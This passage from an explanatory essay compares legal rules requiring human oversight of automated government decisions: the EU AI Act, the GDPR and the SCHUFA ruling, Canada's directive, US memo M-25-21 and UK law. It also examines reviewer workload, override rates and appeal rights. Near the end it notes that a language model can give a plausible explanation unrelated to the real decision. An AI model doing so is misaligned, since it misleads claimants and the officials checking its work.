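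The humanities grantees had better evidence than a second model could provide. The agency's own staff had marked some of the grants as unrelated to the subjects in Trump's orders, and DOGE put them on its cancellation list anyway. If a court had considered whether the cancellations were arbitrary, the government would have had to explain why a short answer from ChatGPT deserved more weight than the staff's assessment. Showing that other chatbots agreed with ChatGPT would not have been enough, since all eight of Yorke's setups agreed on 191 labels that the human coders had not chosen.

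## Laws that require a human decision

The humanities grantees won partly because Congress had specified who could end their grants, and someone else ended them. Few statutes are that specific about decisions officials make with software. The European Union, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have adopted general rules on how much of a decision must stay with people.

| Rule | Who decides | What the human reviewer can do | Who answers |
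|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Software may decide, but people must be able to oversee it | Override any output and stop the system | The supplier for the design, the organisation using it for the staffing |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A person, if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with three exceptions | Intervene at the affected person's request | The organisation in charge of the personal data |
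| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person, at the upper two of four impact levels | Make the final decision | The senior official in charge of the programme |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency chooses | Intervene in ways that suit the use | The agency, whose chief AI officer can waive requirements |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Software may decide, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records | Intervene at the affected person's request | The organisation in charge of the personal data |

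None of the five contains a rule for choosing between two systems that conflict.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely.

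The article gives people the means to intervene but does not require them to examine each case. An agency could let software decide thousands of claims while one supervisor watched for faults, if that level of oversight was appropriate to the risk. Other laws, including the GDPR, might still forbid it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. But it may arrange its own resources, and the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

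An organisation could therefore comply on paper without achieving much. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Finding out whether a trained person notices when to press a stop button requires an experiment, because a checklist can confirm only that the person is trained and has the button.

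The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This comes closest to a rule for settling conflicts, because one checker's refusal is enough to prevent action. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If they judge independently, one false match in a hundred gets past both, but if the second copies the first, one in ten does. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both checkers may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator, so their independence is not assured. EU or national law can also waive the check if it is considered disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

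Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the rules for uses such as policing and public benefits start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The delay fits a trend identified in *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025), which found that governments in the United States, the EU and China were softening their rules on automated decisions to favour innovation.

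### Scores that in effect decide

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A government is more likely to rely on a law that authorises the decision, and that law must include suitable safeguards.

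In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied information. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Germany, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

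The ruling made the company that produced the score answerable, as well as the lender that used it. Otherwise, the applicant could have faced a lender that could not explain the score and a scoring company that claimed it had made no decision. The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose staff nearly always follow a supplier's risk score.

The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions if people are given information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could widen or narrow the range of decisions that need these safeguards without a new act of Parliament.

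A council can meet these duties only if it knows which tools its staff are using. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, particularly those for children with special educational needs. Several described council staff secretly using ChatGPT, sometimes with confidential case notes. The researchers found participants partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that this happens but not how common it is. If ChatGPT shapes a child's assessment without managers knowing, the council can't tell the family or judge whether the human involvement was meaningful.

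### Matching the duty to the risk

Canada's directive, which covers federal departments, links human involvement to the possible harm. Officials complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, ranging from decisions with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

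In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memo that sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should, where appropriate, have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 were designated high-impact, so about seven in eight fall outside these requirements.

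*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) objects to a similar threshold in an earlier US memorandum. The paper describes many ways a state could use AI on unemployment claims, such as converting scanned forms into text, drafting a preliminary decision for an adjudicator or deciding the claim alone. With a single threshold, officials have to treat each use as either fully hazardous or harmless. If they interpret the threshold broadly, an agency might have to consult the public before using software to check for blank forms.

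Martin and colleagues also point out that the human process may be bad, reporting that nearly half of the refusals of food assistance in 2022 involved an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice. A rule that makes useful software too burdensome to adopt leaves those errors in place. But the same paper describes an automated system in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, so human errors don't justify exempting software that decides alone. Martin and colleagues want scrutiny in proportion to a system's autonomy, and Canada's four levels come closer to that than a single threshold does.

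### What the rules imply when two systems conflict

An official with two conflicting outputs has to follow duties written with one system in mind. Under the AI Act, she may disregard either output or both. If the conflict gives her agency reason to think one system endangers people's rights, the agency has to suspend that system, but it may first need to find out which one is at fault. At the upper impact levels of Canada's directive, a person has to make the final decision, but the directive gives her no test for choosing between the outputs. At the lower levels, the conflict may go unnoticed, and the decision depends on which system the department connected to its case files.

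The court in SCHUFA did not consider a lender with two conflicting scores. A lender with one score can follow it automatically, but a lender whose scores conflict needs another way to decide. If an employee examines the file and gives reasons, it is harder to claim that the lender drew strongly on either score. But if the lender always uses the lower score, the decision is still automated.

### Green's case against human oversight

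In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that these policies assume abilities most people lack. Reviewers have to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and much of the research he surveys finds that they do this badly, accepting poor advice and rejecting good advice.

His second argument is that human oversight can make a flawed tool seem legitimate. An agency can defend the tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong, the blame may fall on an employee who had little control over it. Oversight can therefore make an agency more willing to adopt software it should have rejected. The humanities letters illustrate the danger, since they carried the typed signature of an acting chairman whose recommendation DOGE had rejected.

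Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion with an invented example. A city lets software coordinate its services and balance costs against environmental targets. Over time, investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Each output follows from the objectives the city approved, so a reviewer who looks for mistakes in individual outputs finds nothing to override. Santoro wants officials to use the purchase contract to limit what the software may optimise and which data it may use, and to specify when it must pause.

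Green's first argument is strongest for a reviewer who works alone and in a hurry. It is weaker for teams like those in the Colorado child-protection trial, where staff who saw a risk score seem to have made better choices. His second argument doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform, because even an excellent reviewer can't decide whether the government should be scoring people at all.

### Seventy-two seconds per case

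Reviewers may also lack the time to check each decision. An official who had to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. In that time she would have to open the file, read the evidence, compare it with the output and record her answer.

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one official can complete 32 in an eight-hour day, and the agency would need 13 officials to complete all 400. An agency that employs only one has chosen nominal review, whatever its policy on human judgement, because she might have every power listed in Article 14 but no time to use them.

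Martin and colleagues favour regular checks of a random sample of outputs, which they call a "human alongside the loop". The same official could check 32 of the 400 cases properly. If the software is wrong in 20 of the 400, her sample has about an 82 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The agency would probably learn of the problem within a day or two.

But the sample would contain only 1.6 of the errors on average, so more than 18 people a day would still receive a wrong decision until the agency acted. Sampling is a good way to find a faulty system, but it does little to protect each person. It also can't satisfy a rule like Canada's, which requires a person to make every final decision at the upper levels.

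### Audits, reasons and the power to stop

Caputo accepts that reviewers may defer to software and proposes ways to detect it. Auditors would look for approvals of AI recommendations that came too quickly for anyone to have read the file, and would track how often each official overrides the system. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would have to write down their own reasons instead of clicking to accept or reject. In the example above, this requirement would also expose the workload, because nobody can read a file and justify a decision in 72 seconds.

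These checks are part of a larger plan by Caputo, who argues that American law found new ways to supervise expert agencies in three earlier periods and that AI calls for a fourth. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record the system's purpose, test results, changes and responsible officials, and whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the agency's tests had missed.

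Caputo gives a good reason to audit the system as well as the reviewer. An error in software affects every case the software handles until it is fixed, and a correction ordered by a court applies just as widely. When one of thousands of adjudicators is biased, overturning a single decision on appeal may not change how that person decides the next case.

Audits address Green's first argument better than his second. Auditors can establish that a system does what the agency specified, but that doesn't show the specification was right. A test of ChatGPT on the humanities grants could have measured how consistently it answered Fox's question, but not whether the answer was a lawful reason to cancel a grant. Caputo would partly deal with this by making agencies disclose the value judgements in a system, such as which errors they will tolerate. Disclosure would be more useful before the agency adopted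 the system, as Green wants, since courts usually get involved only after someone has been harmed.

Caputo also concedes that his plan would fail if auditing costs rose in step with the complexity of the systems. The dossiers would then only add paperwork. He predicts that audits will become cheaper as agencies reuse them across many cases.

Someone also needs the power to stop a system. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that agencies should name officials who can suspend a system and who accept responsibility when it fails. A reviewer who can only reverse individual outputs cannot prevent the same fault from recurring. Similarly, Robodebt's tribunals could cancel a debt but not end the scheme. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a system and that organisations suspend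 one that endangers people.

### How an override rate can mislead

Managers can easily count overrides, so they may treat the override rate as a measure of good oversight. Suppose the software gets 20 of 400 cases wrong, and three reviewers handle the same cases.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
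| Finds half the errors | 2.5% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 5% | 1 on average | 19 on average | 38 |

The third reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though a manager might think their override rate is ideal because it exactly matches the software's error rate. The second reviewer overrides half as often and reduces wrong decisions the most.

The override rate also changes when the software does. If engineers fix most of the faults and only four errors remain in 400 cases, the second reviewer will override two cases while working just as carefully as before. A manager might mistake the lower rate for automation bias. If the manager then sets an override target, staff can meet it by reversing a few outputs in cases that nobody is likely to appeal.

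Caputo treats a reviewer who never overrides the system, or who seems to do so at random, as evidence that meaningful oversight is missing. A lack of overrides is only a reason to look closer, because the system may have made no mistakes in that reviewer's cases. Random overrides are hard to recognise without knowing which outputs were wrong. An agency could test the reviewer by adding a few files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. It would have to make sure that these files never led to real decisions.

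### When the human does not always win

Most oversight rules assume that when a person and a machine disagree, the person should prevail. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues that this can produce worse results, and gives the example of a doctor and a machine that both examine moles for skin cancer. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, but they make different mistakes. The firm suggests taking a biopsy if either flags a mole, because a missed cancer can kill, while an unnecessary biopsy is a minor inconvenience.

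Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous. The doctor and the machine each miss 10 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless moles, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Cancers missed | Unnecessary biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides | 10 | 90 |
| Biopsy if either raises an alarm | 1 | 171 |
| Biopsy only if both raise an alarm | 19 | 9 |

The either-party rule makes the most mistakes in total. Compared with leaving the decision to the doctor, it prevents nine missed cancers but causes 81 extra biopsies, so it is better if missing a cancer is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor and the machine made the same errors, all three rules would give the results in the first row.

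The biometric check in the AI Act resembles the last row because two people must agree before anyone acts. That makes sense if wrongly detaining someone is worse than missing a match. The lowest-risk rule for Catalan prisoners also requires agreement before a harsh result, but among models rather than people.

An either-party rule suits a government best when an alarm leads only to a closer look. Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of an extra security check before an employee can see confidential documents, after which a person can still make the final decision. But investigating a family is much more intrusive than biopsying a mole, so a child-protection agency would need to be more certain that the extra visits were worth it.

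The firm would let the machine override the person when delay is dangerous, a human error would do much more harm than a machine error, and the person may be impaired. For example, a delivery truck could pull over if its driver fell asleep. Some of these conditions also justify giving TCAS priority in the cockpit.

Another arrangement is to have the person look again when the software disagrees. Debevoise & Plimpton describes a study in *The Lancet* in which software sorted mammograms into clearly normal, uncertain and probably cancerous. Radiologists examined the last two groups without knowing which label the software had chosen. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had marked it as probably cancerous, an alert prompted a second review, and the radiologist could still overrule the software. According to the firm, this reduced both missed cancers and false alarms.

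A benefits office could copy the method by having staff decide before they see the software's answer, with a second look only if the two differ. The office would then have a record of independent human judgements, and could learn more from it than from an override rate. But staff would have to read every file in full, so the office would lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

### The right to contest a decision

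The person affected by a decision may have information that both the software and the reviewer lack. *Challenging the Machine*, written for Lawfare by the organisers of a US workshop on automated decisions, argues that the Constitution's guarantee of due process already entitles people to challenge many government decisions. To do so, they need a notice they can understand. One workshop participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to dispute decisions after Idaho's Medicaid agency adopted an automated assessment of people's needs.

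The organisers recommend that people be able to raise factors the software left out. If the legal test for a benefit is medical necessity but the software considers only a fixed list of conditions, an applicant should be able to present any evidence relevant to medical necessity, so that the list does not replace the legal test. They also want contracts to prevent suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge, which was the obstacle in the SCHUFA case.

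The AI Act gives people a weaker right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle them to have the decision changed, so they would need to rely on the GDPR or national law. It also does not explicitly require disclosure that a second system disagreed, although a person could argue that a clear explanation of the system's role should include this.

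Caputo suggests that AI could replace form letters with individual explanations, telling a disability claimant, for example, which medical evidence was missing. Accurate explanations would be an improvement, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and the claimant would then address the wrong point on appeal. Caputo recommends that agencies check each explanation against the evidence in the file.

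Some proposals would also let people opt out of automated processing. Martin and colleagues warn that if many did so, an agency would have to run two systems, which could delay everyone's claims. Their objection is strongest against opting out of minor uses, such as checking forms for blank answers. It is much weaker against a right to human review after an adverse decision, because only people who dispute the result would use it.

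The Lawfare article notes that one person's challenge can reveal an error that affects many others. That depends on the agency recording which system and version contributed to each overturned decision. A cluster of successful appeals can then lead it to suspend the system and reopen similar cases, including those of people who never appealed.
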